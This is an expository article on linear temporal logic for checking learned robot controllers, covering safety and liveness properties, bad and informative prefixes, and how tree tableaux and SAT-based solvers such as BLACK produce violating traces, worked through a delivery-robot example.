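# Finite counterexamples from temporal-logic tableaux as evidence of safety violations in learned controllers

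## Traces, temporal logic, and the difference between safety and liveness

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time. It can express that a robot must always slow down after meeting a person, or that it must keep returning to its charging dock. A run of the system that breaks such a requirement is a counterexample. Software can find counterexamples by building a tableau, which is a tree or graph that breaks a formula into what must hold now and what must hold next. It can also search a model of the system, simulate the system, or monitor the system as it runs. Engineers first used these methods on circuits and concurrent programs, and now use them on learned controllers, whose faults generally can't be found by reading the code.

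Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) introduced temporal logic to computer science. Pnueli wanted to reason about programs that never halt. An operating system, for example, is correct if it keeps responding properly to requests, since it never produces a final answer to check. His model of a system consisted only of a set of states, a relation specifying which states can follow which, and an initial state. He listed robot-driving programs among the systems it covered.

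### A learned controller in closed loop

A learned controller is a trained policy, usually a neural network, that chooses actions from observations. In reinforcement learning, training consists of trying actions and adjusting the network to collect more of a numerical reward. Raising the reward gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. A survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, adds common criticisms of deep networks: they are hard to interpret, they perform poorly in situations unlike their training, and an adversary can mislead them with altered inputs.

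Whether the network's action does harm depends on what the surroundings do next, so safety has to be assessed for the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the environment it observes and acts on. At each step, the controller observes the environment and picks an action, and the environment changes. In the setting of Kresse and colleagues, the controller picks an action at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between, which divides the machine's continuous motion into discrete steps. They give the example of a car that is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle. A check of that single state would pass the car because it hasn't hit anything yet, even though it will collide a few steps later.

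A run of the closed loop is a sequence of states, and a real robot's state may include its position, its speed, its battery level and where people in the corridor are standing. An LTL formula refers to these details indirectly, through atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one state, such as "a person is near". A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it, which turns the run s0 s1 s2 … into the trace L(s0) L(s1) L(s2) …. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes these labels as the only way a temporal-logic requirement can refer to what happens in the system.

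Labels are easy to compute in a simulator. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for policies that carry out tasks written in LTL. In its navigation tasks, code compares the robot's position with coloured regions on the floor; in its robot-arm tasks, the code uses contact information. At each step the environment returns the set of true propositions. A robot in a real corridor does not have access to these truth values, so a program has to infer "near" from sensor readings. If the program misses a person, the trace is wrong at that step, and applying temporal logic to the trace cannot correct the error.

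### The delivery robot

One example is a delivery robot with three propositions: near (a person is near), slow (the robot is moving slowly or standing still) and dock (the robot is at its dock). Its closed loop has four states.

| State | True propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | dock, slow | s1 |
| s1 | none | s0, s2 |
| s2 | near | s2, s3 |
| s3 | near, slow | s3, s0 |

The robot starts at the dock (s0) and drives off at speed into an empty corridor (s1). It then either returns to the dock or meets a person (s2). If it meets a person, it either brakes (s3) or fails to brake and stays in s2. Once slow, it can stay beside the person or return to the dock. Where the table lists two next states, the controller, the person or chance may determine which one follows, and the table does not record which of these it is. If the table also gave probabilities, the closed loop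 would be a random process that generates infinite runs. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) treats a policy joined to a labelled model of its environment in this way.

The robot must satisfy two requirements. The first, G(near → X slow), means that whenever a person is near, the robot is slow at the next step. The second, G F dock, means that the robot returns to its dock again and again.

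### Reading a formula

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace σ0 σ1 σ2 …, where each σi is a set of propositions. (For a system that halts, the convention is to repeat its last state forever.) A bare proposition such as dock is true of the trace if it belongs to σ0. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" work as they do in ordinary logic. The temporal operators move the point of evaluation along the trace:

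- X φ, "next", is true if φ is true of the trace starting at position 1. X slow: the robot is slow at the next step.
- F φ, "eventually", is true if φ is true starting at some position k ≥ 0. F dock: the robot is at its dock now or will be at some later step.
- G φ, "always", is true if φ is true starting at every position. G slow: the robot never goes fast.
- φ U ψ, "until", is true if ψ is true starting at some position k ≥ 0 and φ is true starting at every position before k. slow U dock: the robot stays slow until it docks, and it does dock.

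Two conventions tend to confuse newcomers. The present counts as part of the future, so F dock is already true of a run that starts in s0. And φ U ψ is false if ψ never holds, however long φ does. F φ is an abbreviation for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ.

The meaning of these formulas depends on how the operators are nested. In G(near → X slow), the X gives the robot one step to react; without it, the robot would break the rule the moment somebody stepped out of a doorway. G F dock requires F dock to be true at every position, so in an infinite trace the robot must be at the dock infinitely often. F dock alone would be a useless requirement here, because the robot satisfies it by starting at the dock. F G dock requires that the robot eventually docks and stays there forever.

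Requirements of this form are common in work on learned policies. One task in the benchmark of Guo and colleagues is to visit a blue and a green region infinitely often without ever entering a yellow or a magenta one. Manganaris and colleagues use a robot that must keep visiting two offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

A system satisfies a formula if all its runs do, so one violating run refutes the claim that the system satisfies it. This does not hold for probabilistic requirements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with requirements of the form "a run satisfies φ with probability at least p", and a single bad run does not refute a claim that 99 percent of runs are good.

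### Safety and liveness

Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), where a safety property states that something will not happen and a liveness property states that something must happen. He separated them because he needed different techniques to prove them. These definitions were informal, and in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport dates the rigorous definition of safety to his own work in 1984 and that of liveness to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider a year later.

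Both definitions treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that satisfy it. The central notion is the bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define it as a finite trace x such that, for every infinite trace y, x followed by y violates the property. No continuation can rescue it. A property P is then a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. In symbols, for every infinite trace σ:

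σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for all infinite β, σ0…σi β ∉ P.

For a liveness property, by contrast, no finite trace is bad. Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) defines P as a liveness property if for every finite trace α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

The robot's first requirement is a safety property. If a trace violates G(near → X slow), there is a position i where near is true and slow is false at i + 1, so the trace up to i + 1 is a bad prefix. A shortcut that Kupferman and Vardi credit to A. P. Sistla gives the same result. If a formula can be rewritten so that "not" appears only directly in front of propositions and the only temporal operators are G and X, it is a safety formula. The robot's requirement passes this test because it can be rewritten as G(¬near ∨ X slow).

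G F dock is a liveness property because any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it by making dock true at every later step. The same continuation works for every finite trace, though the definition of liveness does not require this. Alpern and Schneider considered requiring a single continuation but decided against it, because that would exclude properties they thought were clearly liveness properties. Adapted to a robot, their example says that if the robot starts at the dock, then from some point on it is always slow, and otherwise from some point on it is never slow. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy this property, but the right continuation depends on whether the robot started at the dock.

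Both definitions range over all conceivable continuations, including ones the robot cannot produce. For example, the robot can't stay at its dock forever, because s0 leads only to s1, but "dock forever" still counts as a continuation when we ask whether G F dock is a liveness property. This is useful for bad prefixes. If every conceivable continuation of a finite trace violates the property, the trace stays bad whatever the controller and the people in the corridor do next, and we can know this without a model of either.

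### Every requirement splits in two

Many requirements, such as slow U dock, are neither safety nor liveness properties. A robot that goes fast before reaching its dock has produced a bad prefix, so slow U dock is not a liveness property. A robot that stays slow forever and never docks violates the requirement without producing a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property either. The requirement is the conjunction of a safety property, "the robot is never fast before its first docking", and a liveness property, "the robot eventually docks".

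Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the construction is easy to follow without it. Given a property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of traces that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix for P. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it must satisfy P, and the intersection of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in L. If the finite trace is bad for P, all its continuations are in L. Otherwise, at least one continuation satisfies P.

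For the robot's two requirements taken together, S is the slowing rule, and every failure that a finite trace can establish is a failure of that rule. In general, S contains everything in a requirement that a finite trace could refute. This particular split is informative because the same paper also proves that, when a system has more than one possible state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. The first consists of P plus all traces that eventually stay in one state, a, forever. The second consists of P plus all traces that eventually stay in a different state, b, forever. Both sets are liveness properties, and they overlap only in P.

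*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) later gave a mechanical way to split a property into its safety and liveness parts when the property is given as a deterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. Deleting the states from which the machine can't reach a marked state, then marking all the others, gives a machine that accepts the safety part. Making the same deletions in the original machine, then adding one marked state that loops to itself on every input and sending every missing transition there, gives a machine that accepts the liveness part. The paper also connected each class with a proof method. Safety proofs use an invariant, which is true at the start and preserved by every move. Liveness proofs use a well-foundedness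 argument, typically based on a quantity that falls as the system runs and cannot fall forever.

### Two runs of the robot

The run s0 s1 s2 s2 has the trace {dock, slow}, {}, {near}, {near}. The third set contains near and the fourth lacks slow, so the robot has broken the slowing rule. Nothing it does later can undo the violation, so the trace is a bad prefix. It is also minimal, because without the last set the robot could still have slowed in time. Anyone who has the formula can check the violation by looking at the third and fourth sets. Some bad prefixes are harder to read. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if, like this one, it contains the whole reason for the violation. Of the seven moves in the table, only the one from s2 to itself breaks the rule.

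G F dock has no bad prefixes, so a run that violates it has to be infinite, a point that *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) makes about liveness counterexamples in general. Such a run can be written as a lasso, which is a stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) defines a lasso as a finite path whose last state equals an earlier one, so that the stretch between them can repeat forever. One example for the robot is s0 s1 s2 (s3 forever), in which it meets a person, brakes as it should, and then stays slow beside that person forever. This run satisfies the slowing rule at every step but violates G F dock because the robot never returns to its dock.

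Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper showed that if a finite-state system violates an LTL formula, at least one violating run is a lasso. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) restates this result and points out that it does not carry over directly to systems with infinitely many states. A controller that reads real-valued sensors may well be such a system, and it may never return to exactly the same state.

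Suppose an engineer has a log in which the robot enters s3 and stays there for a thousand steps. The log does not refute G F dock, because the next move could be to s0. No log could confirm it either, which makes this a standard example in the study of monitorability, the question of which properties a finite trace can decide. To refute the requirement, the engineer must also show that the loop can repeat forever. This requires the state at the end of the loop to be the same as the state at its start in every respect that affects what happens next, including any memory inside the controller. It also requires that nothing force the robot out. Pnueli ran into this second condition with concurrent programs, and required the scheduler to be fair, meaning that no processor that is ready to run waits forever. A similar assumption about the corridor, that the person always walks away eventually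 and the robot then goes home, would rule out the lasso. Probabilities can have much the same effect. If the robot leaves s3 with a chance of one in ten at each step, the chance that it is still there after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the chance that it stays forever is zero, although the loop is still in the table.

The two runs are equally short when written down. The one that violates the safety requirement refutes it for anyone who trusts a couple of labels. The one that violates the liveness requirement refutes it only for someone who also accepts that the loop repeats forever, which nobody can observe. If either run came from a model, we also need to know whether the real robot would ever behave that way.

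## How a tableau turns a formula into a violating trace

The delivery robot's two violating runs came from reading a four-row table of its moves, but a tableau uses only the requirement. A trace violates a formula exactly when it satisfies the formula's negation, so the method negates the requirement and tries to build a trace that satisfies the negation. If it succeeds, that trace violates the requirement. If every attempt fails, no system could violate the requirement.

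Logicians call a formula satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. For the robot's two requirements, the formulas to test are:

- F(near ∧ X ¬slow), the negation of G(near → X slow). At some step a person is near, and at the next step the robot is not slow.
- F G ¬dock, the negation of G F dock. From some step on, the robot is never at its dock.

Both come from rewriting "not always" as "eventually not" and "not eventually" as "always not". The first also uses the fact that every step of an infinite trace has exactly one next step, so ¬X slow and X ¬slow mean the same thing.

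The easiest LTL tableau method to run by hand is the tree that Reynolds introduced in *A New Rule for LTL Tableaux* (2016). Reynolds's longer report, *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2018), gives the full rules and proofs.

### Breaking a formula into now and next

Each node of the tree has a label, which is a set of formulas that must all be true at one step of the trace. The root's label contains only the negated requirement. Rules then replace formulas in the label with simpler ones:

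| Formula | Replacement |
|---|---|
| α ∧ β | α and β |
| α ∨ β | either α or β |
| G α | α and X G α |
| F α | either α or X F α |
| α U β | either β, or both α and X(α U β) |

An "either" gives the node two children, one for each choice, and both keep the rest of the label. The last three rows split a statement about the whole future into a condition on the present step and a condition on the next. G α is true if α is true now and G α is true at the next step. F α is true if either α is true now or F α is true at the next step. Reynolds's full system has twenty-five rules because it also covers negated formulas and treats the usual abbreviations as separate operators. Ten would be enough for a minimal version of the language.

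Eventually no formula can be broken down further, and the label contains only propositions, negated propositions and formulas that begin with X or ¬X. Reynolds calls such a label poised if it is not empty and contains no contradiction. The TRANSITION rule then moves to the next step of the trace. It gives the node one child, whose label contains α for each X α in the parent's label, ¬α for each ¬X α, and nothing else. For example, the child of {near, X ¬slow} is labelled {¬slow}.

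A branch ends in a tick if it succeeds and in a cross if it fails. The CONTRADICTION rule crosses a node whose label contains both a formula and its negation. The EMPTY rule ticks a node whose label is empty, because the trace has no obligations left. A single tick shows that the formula is satisfiable, so a solver can stop there. If every branch ends in a cross, the formula is unsatisfiable.

### When a label comes back

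With only these rules, the formula G p would produce an endless branch: {p, X G p}, then {G p}, then {p, X G p} again. Here, ticking the branch when a label repeats would give a correct answer, the trace in which p is true at every step. But a repeated label does not always justify ticking a branch, as Reynolds shows with the formula G(p ∧ q) ∧ F ¬p. This formula is the negation of "if p and q are always true, then p is always true", which no trace can violate.

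The rules for ∧ and G lead to the label {p, q, X G(p ∧ q), F ¬p}. The F rule then gives two children. One contains both p and ¬p, so CONTRADICTION crosses it. The other postpones ¬p and has the poised label {p, q, X G(p ∧ q), X F ¬p}. After a TRANSITION, the same steps lead back to this label. Repeating them forever would give a trace in which p and q are always true, which does not satisfy F ¬p because ¬p is postponed at every step. A solver that accepted this trace would report a violation of a requirement that cannot be violated.

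The LOOP rule therefore has a condition about X-eventualities, which are formulas of the form X F β or X(α U β) in a poised label. A later node fulfils one if its label contains β. LOOP ticks a node v if some earlier node u on the same branch has a poised label that includes everything in v's label, and the nodes after u, up to and including v, fulfil every X-eventuality in u's label. An engineer could write the example with a negated requirement, as G(p ∧ q) ∧ ¬G p. This contains no F or U, but ¬G p also requires something to happen at an unspecified later step, so the 2016 paper counts X ¬G β as an X-eventuality too, fulfilled by ¬β.

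The tableau also needs rules to end branches that LOOP cannot tick. PRUNE applies when the same poised label appears for the third time on a branch, at nodes u, v and w. It crosses w if every X-eventuality fulfilled between v and w was already fulfilled between u and v. PRUNE0 crosses a branch at the second appearance of a poised label if the label contains at least one X-eventuality and none of them is fulfilled between the two appearances. PRUNE0 ends the remaining branch for G(p ∧ q) ∧ F ¬p.

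PRUNE has to wait for a label's third appearance because some traces must return to the same label before they have fulfilled every eventuality. In another of Reynolds's examples, a is true at every other step, b1 and b2 must each be true infinitely often, and no two of the three can be true together. A satisfying trace might repeat the sequence a, b1, a, b2. When it first returns to a, the label repeats but only b1 has been fulfilled, so crossing the branch there would lose the trace. At the next return, both eventualities have been fulfilled, and LOOP ticks the branch.

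### Two tableaux for the robot

In the tableau for the slowing rule, A stands for near ∧ X ¬slow. The "Step" column gives the position in the trace.

| Node | Label | Step | Rule and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F A | 0 | F: children 2 and 6 |
| 2 | A | 0 | ∧: child 3 |
| 3 | near, X ¬slow | 0 | TRANSITION: child 4 |
| 4 | ¬slow | 1 | TRANSITION: child 5 |
| 5 | (empty) | 2 | EMPTY: tick |
| 6 | X F A | 0 | TRANSITION: child 7 |
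| 7 | F A | 1 | F: children 8 and 12 |
| 8 | A | 1 | ∧: child 9 |
| 9 | near, X ¬slow | 1 | TRANSITION: child 10 |
| 10 | ¬slow | 2 | TRANSITION: child 11 |
| 11 | (empty) | 3 | EMPTY: tick |
| 12 | X F A | 1 | PRUNE0: cross |

A solver could stop at node 5. The branch that ends there requires a person to be near at step 0 and the robot not to be slow at step 1. It requires nothing of any later step, so any two-step trace that meets these requirements is a bad prefix for the slowing rule. There are sixteen such prefixes, because the branch leaves two of the three propositions open at each step.

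The branch to node 11 describes the same violation occurring one step later. Node 12 postpones the violation again. It has the same label as node 6, and the eventuality has not been fulfilled between them, so PRUNE0 crosses node 12.

The tableau for the docking requirement has the same shape but ends differently.

| Node | Label | Step | Rule and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F G ¬dock | 0 | F: children 2 and 6 |
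| 2 | G ¬dock | 0 | G: child 3 |
| 3 | ¬dock, X G ¬dock | 0 | TRANSITION: child 4 |
| 4 | G ¬dock | 1 | G: child 5 |
| 5 | ¬dock, X G ¬dock | 1 | LOOP back to 3: tick |
| 6 | X F G ¬dock | 0 | TRANSITION: child 7 |
| 7 | F G ¬dock | 1 | F: children 8 and 12 |
| 8 | G ¬dock | 1 | G: child 9 |
| 9 | ¬dock, X G ¬dock | 1 | TRANSITION: child 10 |
| 10 | G ¬dock | 2 | G: child 11 |
| 11 | ¬dock, X G ¬dock | 2 | LOOP back to 9: tick |
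| 12 | X F G ¬dock | 1 | PRUNE0: cross |

No branch reaches an empty label this time, because every TRANSITION brings G ¬dock back. Node 5 repeats the label of node 3, which contains no X-eventuality, so LOOP ticks the branch at once. The result is a lasso without a stem, in which a single step where dock is false repeats forever. The branch to node 11 gives a lasso with a one-step stem and does not constrain that first step. The robot's run s0 s1 s2 (s3 forever) fits this description.

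A tick from EMPTY always yields a bad prefix, but one may also exist when the tick comes from LOOP. For example, if the negated requirement is near ∧ G(slow ∨ ¬slow), every trace that begins with near satisfies it, so a single step where near holds is already a bad prefix. But the G rule keeps putting its formula back in the label, so the branch can only end by LOOP.

### Why ticks and crosses can be trusted

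Reynolds reads a trace off each ticked branch. Each TRANSITION marks off one step, at which the propositions in the poised label are true and all others are false. If the branch ended by EMPTY, the trace continues forever with every proposition false, although any other continuation would also work. If it ended by LOOP, the trace jumps back to the step where the repeated label first appeared. Reynolds then proves, by induction on formula structure, that every formula in a label is true at that label's step. The U case relies on LOOP's condition about eventualities.

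The construction also terminates. Labels contain only parts of the original formula, their negations and a few versions with X in front. For a formula of length n, this makes at most 4n formulas and therefore at most 2^(4n) different labels. A long enough branch must repeat labels, and then LOOP or one of the PRUNE rules ends it. Most tableaux use far fewer labels than the bound allows. For example, F(near ∧ X ¬slow) has length 6 if we count each operator and proposition once, so the bound is 2^24, or about 17 million labels, but its tableau uses only six. Still, satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete, and no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

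Proving that crosses can be trusted is harder. Reynolds shows that if some trace satisfies the formula, every finished tableau contains a tick, whatever order the solver applies the rules in. The proof uses the satisfying trace to pick a path down the tree. At each split, the path follows a child whose formulas are all true of the trace at the current step, and at each TRANSITION it moves one step along the trace. CONTRADICTION therefore never applies on this path.

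If the path reaches a node w that PRUNE has crossed, we jump back up to v, which has the same label, and continue from there without moving back in the trace. These jumps cannot continue forever, because the trace fulfils each eventuality after finitely many steps, and PRUNE's condition rules out any later jump to a point above the node where that happens. Once the path has fulfilled every eventuality in the repeated label, LOOP would have ticked the branch before PRUNE could cross it, so the path must end at a tick.

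The first proof, about ticks, doesn't use the PRUNE rules. A programming error in PRUNE could therefore make a solver miss a violation, but it couldn't make the solver report one that doesn't exist.

### From graphs to trees to SAT solvers

Pierre Wolper's tableau of the 1980s, the first for LTL, is a graph with one node for each label. The first pass builds the graph, and the second repeatedly deletes nodes that have no successors or whose eventualities no path can fulfil. For G(p ∧ q) ∧ F ¬p, the graph contains a cycle through the repeated label, and the second pass deletes it because no path from there reaches ¬p. The drawback is that the solver has to build the whole graph, which can be large, before it can answer.

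Stefan Schwendimann's 1998 tableau is close to a tree and needs only one pass. A branch stops as soon as a label repeats. Each node keeps a record of how far back up the branch its descendants can loop and which eventualities they leave unfulfilled. The solver may have to combine the records of both children before it can decide anything about their parent. In the example with a, b1 and b2, one branch fulfils b1 and another fulfils b2, and the solver has to combine them. In Reynolds's tableau, a single branch contains the whole lasso, so a solver can explore branches in parallel without communication between them.

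In Reynolds's own comparison, the new tableau took 3,087 steps on this example and Schwendimann's took 3,933. With four recurring propositions instead of two, the new tableau took 7.25 seconds and Schwendimann's took 15.9. On a standard benchmark formula of length 277, the times were nearly equal, at 109 and 112 seconds. Reynolds also cites experiments from 2010 in which Schwendimann's tree consistently beat Wolper's graph, sometimes drastically, even though the worst case for a tree can be exponentially worse than for a graph.

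In 2016, Bertello, Gigante and colleagues presented *Leviathan*, a fast implementation of Reynolds's rules. On 3,723 benchmark formulas it was comparable in speed to five leading tools, and Reynolds reports that it used significantly less memory. It was weak at propositional reasoning because it worked through the "either" choices more or less by brute force.

The BLACK solver hands those choices to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, describe the principle. BLACK never builds the tree. It writes a Boolean formula that represents all branches up to depth k, with a separate copy of each proposition for each step, and increases k until it has an answer. At each depth there are three checks:

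1. If every branch has already run into a contradiction, the negated requirement is unsatisfiable.
2. If some branch ends by EMPTY or LOOP, it is satisfiable, and the SAT solver's values spell out the trace.
3. If the PRUNE rule cuts every branch that is left, it is unsatisfiable.

The second check succeeds at k = 1 for both of the robot's formulas. Without the third check, the search might never stop on an unsatisfiable formula.

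BLACK's developers tested it on 4,181 formulas with a limit of five minutes each. It did considerably better than Leviathan and an older tool that implements both graph and tree tableaux. It also outperformed one of the model checker nuXmv's two modes for this task. Against the other mode, it did better on satisfiable formulas and worse on unsatisfiable ones, which the developers attributed to the encoding of PRUNE, whose size grows with the cube of k.

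*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared a runtime monitor that uses BLACK with one based on automata. In every case where only the BLACK-based monitor timed out, the correct final verdict was one that no later event could change, probably because BLACK has to prove unsatisfiability to reach such a verdict. BLACK therefore works best when a violating trace exists and the task is to produce one. Proving that a given prefix is bad is harder for it, because it must prove that no continuation satisfies the requirement.

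### Numbers in place of yes-or-no facts

"Near" and "slow" stand for conditions on numbers, such as a distance and a speed. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante extended BLACK to a logic in which formulas about data replace propositions. One of their examples is G(x > 5) ∧ F(x < 0), which is unsatisfiable because x cannot always exceed 5 and also fall below 0. The logic can also refer to the next value of a variable. The negated slowing rule could then require a step where the distance is below 2 metres and the next speed is above 0.3 metres per second, and a solver would return a trace with actual distances and speeds.

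The drawback is that the problem becomes semi-decidable. The procedure will find a violating trace if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. This holds when the underlying theory, such as arithmetic with addition and comparison, is decidable.

This extension works with finite traces, which changes what some formulas mean. X slow is false at the last step of a finite trace, because there is no next step. If a log ends while a person is near, G(near → X slow) is false for that reason alone. The logic therefore also has a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step. G F dock fits finite traces even less well, because on them it is true exactly when the robot is at its dock at the last step.

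Conventions also differ between authors. Huang and Cleaveland (2019), in *A Tableau Construction for Finite Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, allow the empty trace, and their "always" includes a position just past the end of the trace, where no proposition is true. Even G slow is therefore unsatisfiable in their logic, and an engineer who overlooked this would conclude that every possible log violates it. They give a rewriting that restores the intended meaning.

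Signal temporal logic describes real-valued signals and expresses explicit time limits by attaching intervals to its operators. Beatrice Melani, Ezio Bartocci and Michele Chiari built a tree-shaped tableau for it in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025). To save work on long intervals, their tableau could skip steps at which nothing seemed to change. In *STLSat* (2026), Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, a team that includes two of the original three researchers, showed that these skips could produce wrong answers.

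Their example constrains a signal x in two ways. At every step from 0 to 5, x must be non-negative either at that step or two steps later. At every step from 3 to 5, x must be negative. No signal can satisfy both constraints, because x is negative at step 3 and so must be non-negative at step 5, where it must also be negative. The old tableau jumped from step 3 to step 5 and wrongly moved the obligation for step 5 to step 7. It found no conflict there, so it accepted the formula and returned a signal that does not satisfy it.

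Zamponi and colleagues replaced the rule with one that jumps only when the skipped steps cannot hide a conflict. They proved the new version correct by hand and formalised the proof in the proof assistant Lean, with help from the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol. If the tableau returns a wrong trace, the error is easy to catch, since anyone can evaluate the formula on that trace. The old rule could also cause a wrong "unsatisfiable" result, which is harder to catch because the user has no trace to check.

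Their solver runs the new tableau alongside two translations for general-purpose solvers. On one set of random formulas, the tableau was the fastest of the three for 702 of the 1,016 satisfiable formulas and 227 of the 413 unsatisfiable ones. On a set of 37 requirements for a cyber-physical system, the tableau had found no answer after 120 seconds, while one of the translations took 0.02 seconds. For plain LTL, a broad 2011 comparison that Reynolds cites also found no single best approach.

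### A conceivable violation and this robot's violation

Satisfiability checks are most useful before anyone tests a controller. If the negated requirement is unsatisfiable, no controller can break the requirement, so the requirement is useless as a test. If the requirement itself is unsatisfiable, every controller breaks it, and a counterexample shows a fault in the specification. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses BLACK to look for the second problem in requirements that language models have translated into LTL. The user gets either a trace that satisfies all the requirements or a smaller set of them that already conflicts. In an irrigation controller example from Zamponi and colleagues, one requirement called for strong water flow at regular intervals and another for long periods of low flow after each watering. Their solver found the conflict in under a second.

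Both of the robot's requirements pass these checks, so each can be satisfied and each can be violated. But the tableaux have not used any information about the robot, and neither ticked branch for the slowing rule is one of its runs. The first branch requires a person near at step 0, when the robot is at its dock with nobody near. The second requires a person near at step 1, when the corridor is empty. The robot's earliest violation is s0 s1 s2 s2, with a person near at step 2. The tableau has no branch for it because PRUNE0 stopped the search at node 12. Stopping there is correct, since a tableau only has to find one satisfying trace if any exist.

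Suppose an engineer repairs the controller so that it always brakes, which removes the move from s2 to itself. The robot then obeys the slowing rule on every run, but the tableau for F(near ∧ X ¬slow) still has the same two ticks. To find out what this robot can do, the search has to include its moves. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante add formulas for the system's initial states and transitions to the property they want to test, while model checkers combine the system with an automaton for the negated requirement. Both methods require someone to first describe how the controller and its surroundings behave.

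## Which finite traces prove a violation

Any trace that fits a tableau branch with an empty label at its end is a bad prefix, but some bad prefixes fit no such branch. Kupferman and Vardi worked out what distinguishes the two kinds of bad prefix and how much computation it takes to detect them. Their results affect both the program that has to stop the robot and the person who later has to agree, from the log, that the robot broke a rule.

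Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a run with one bad prefix has infinitely many. The shortest, called the minimal bad prefix, ends at the earliest moment when anyone could know that the requirement has failed, though a reader of the trace may not be able to see the failure yet.

### A violation that is hard to see

Kupferman and Vardi's example is G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)). For the delivery robot, let p be slow and q be dock. At every step, the robot must either be slow or, one step later, be both at its dock and not at its dock. The second condition is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G slow. The robot violates it by driving off. The path s0 s1 has the trace {dock, slow}, {}, which is already a minimal bad prefix.

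The robot is not slow at the last step of this trace, so the original formula's verdict depends on a next step that the trace doesn't have. Someone checking the trace has to notice that no next step could satisfy the formula. That is easy here, but in a long requirement the conflicting parts may be far apart. In general, recognizing a bad prefix is as hard as deciding satisfiability, because the empty trace is a bad prefix exactly when no trace satisfies the requirement.

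An informative prefix avoids this problem. To test whether a trace σ0 … σn is informative for a requirement ψ, we first write ¬ψ so that "not" appears only in front of propositions. The trace is informative if we can assign a set of formulas L(i) to each step i so that:

- L(0) contains ¬ψ.
- Each proposition or negated proposition in L(i) is true at step i.
- For every other formula in L(i), the sets meet the demands of the tableau rules, with demands on the present step in L(i) and demands on the next step in L(i+1). Where a rule offers a choice, one alternative is enough.
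- L(n+1), the set for the step after the trace ends, is empty.

Kupferman and Vardi call such an assignment a witness. The robot's run s0 s1 s2 s2 has one for the slowing rule, where A again stands for near ∧ X ¬slow:

| Step | True propositions | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock, slow | F A |
| 1 | none | F A |
| 2 | near | F A, A, near, X ¬slow |
| 3 | near | ¬slow |
| 4 | (trace has ended) | (empty) |

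A reader can check the table row by row without considering what the robot might do later. Kupferman and Vardi also give an algorithm that fills in the sets from the last step back to the first to decide whether a trace is informative. Its running time grows with the length of the trace times the length of the formula.

The two-step trace s0 s1 has no witness for the violation of G(slow ∨ (X dock ∧ X ¬dock)). The negation is F(¬slow ∧ (X ¬dock ∨ X dock)), so a witness would need dock or ¬dock in the set for the step after the trace ends, but that set must be empty. Adding any third step gives the trace a witness, since the robot is either at its dock or not. The shortest informative prefix is therefore one step longer than the shortest bad prefix.

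*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes a witness as a finite accepting tableau. In Reynolds's tree, the labels along a branch that ends by EMPTY form a witness. But the tree need not contain a branch for every informative prefix, and it has none for the run in the table.

### Three levels of safety

Kupferman and Vardi use informative prefixes to sort safety formulas into three levels:

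- A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative. Their example is G p.
- It is accidentally safe if some bad prefixes are not informative, but every violating trace has an informative one. G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)) is an example.
- It is pathologically safe if some violating trace has no informative prefix at all. Their example is [G(q ∨ F G p) ∧ G(r ∨ F G ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r.

In the pathological example, if q is false at one step and r at another, the part in square brackets requires p to be true forever from some point on and also false forever from some point on, which is impossible. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G q ∨ G r, and a trace is bad once it contains a step without q and a step without r. But a witness has to be built from the formula as written, so it would have to show that p is false infinitely often or that p is true infinitely often. At least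 one of these holds for every infinite trace, but no finite trace can establish either.

Bauer and colleagues give simpler examples. The three formulas below are all equivalent to G p, but they differ in what a witness must still contain after a step where p is false.

| Formula | Negation | Still needed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | F ¬p | nothing | intentionally safe |
| G(p ∨ X false) | F(¬p ∧ X true) | one more step | accidentally safe |
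| G(p ∨ F false) | F(¬p ∧ G true) | every later step | pathologically safe |

The level therefore depends on how an engineer writes a requirement, not just on which traces satisfy it. The slowing rule is intentionally safe as written, because every bad trace for it contains a step with `near` followed by a step without `slow`.

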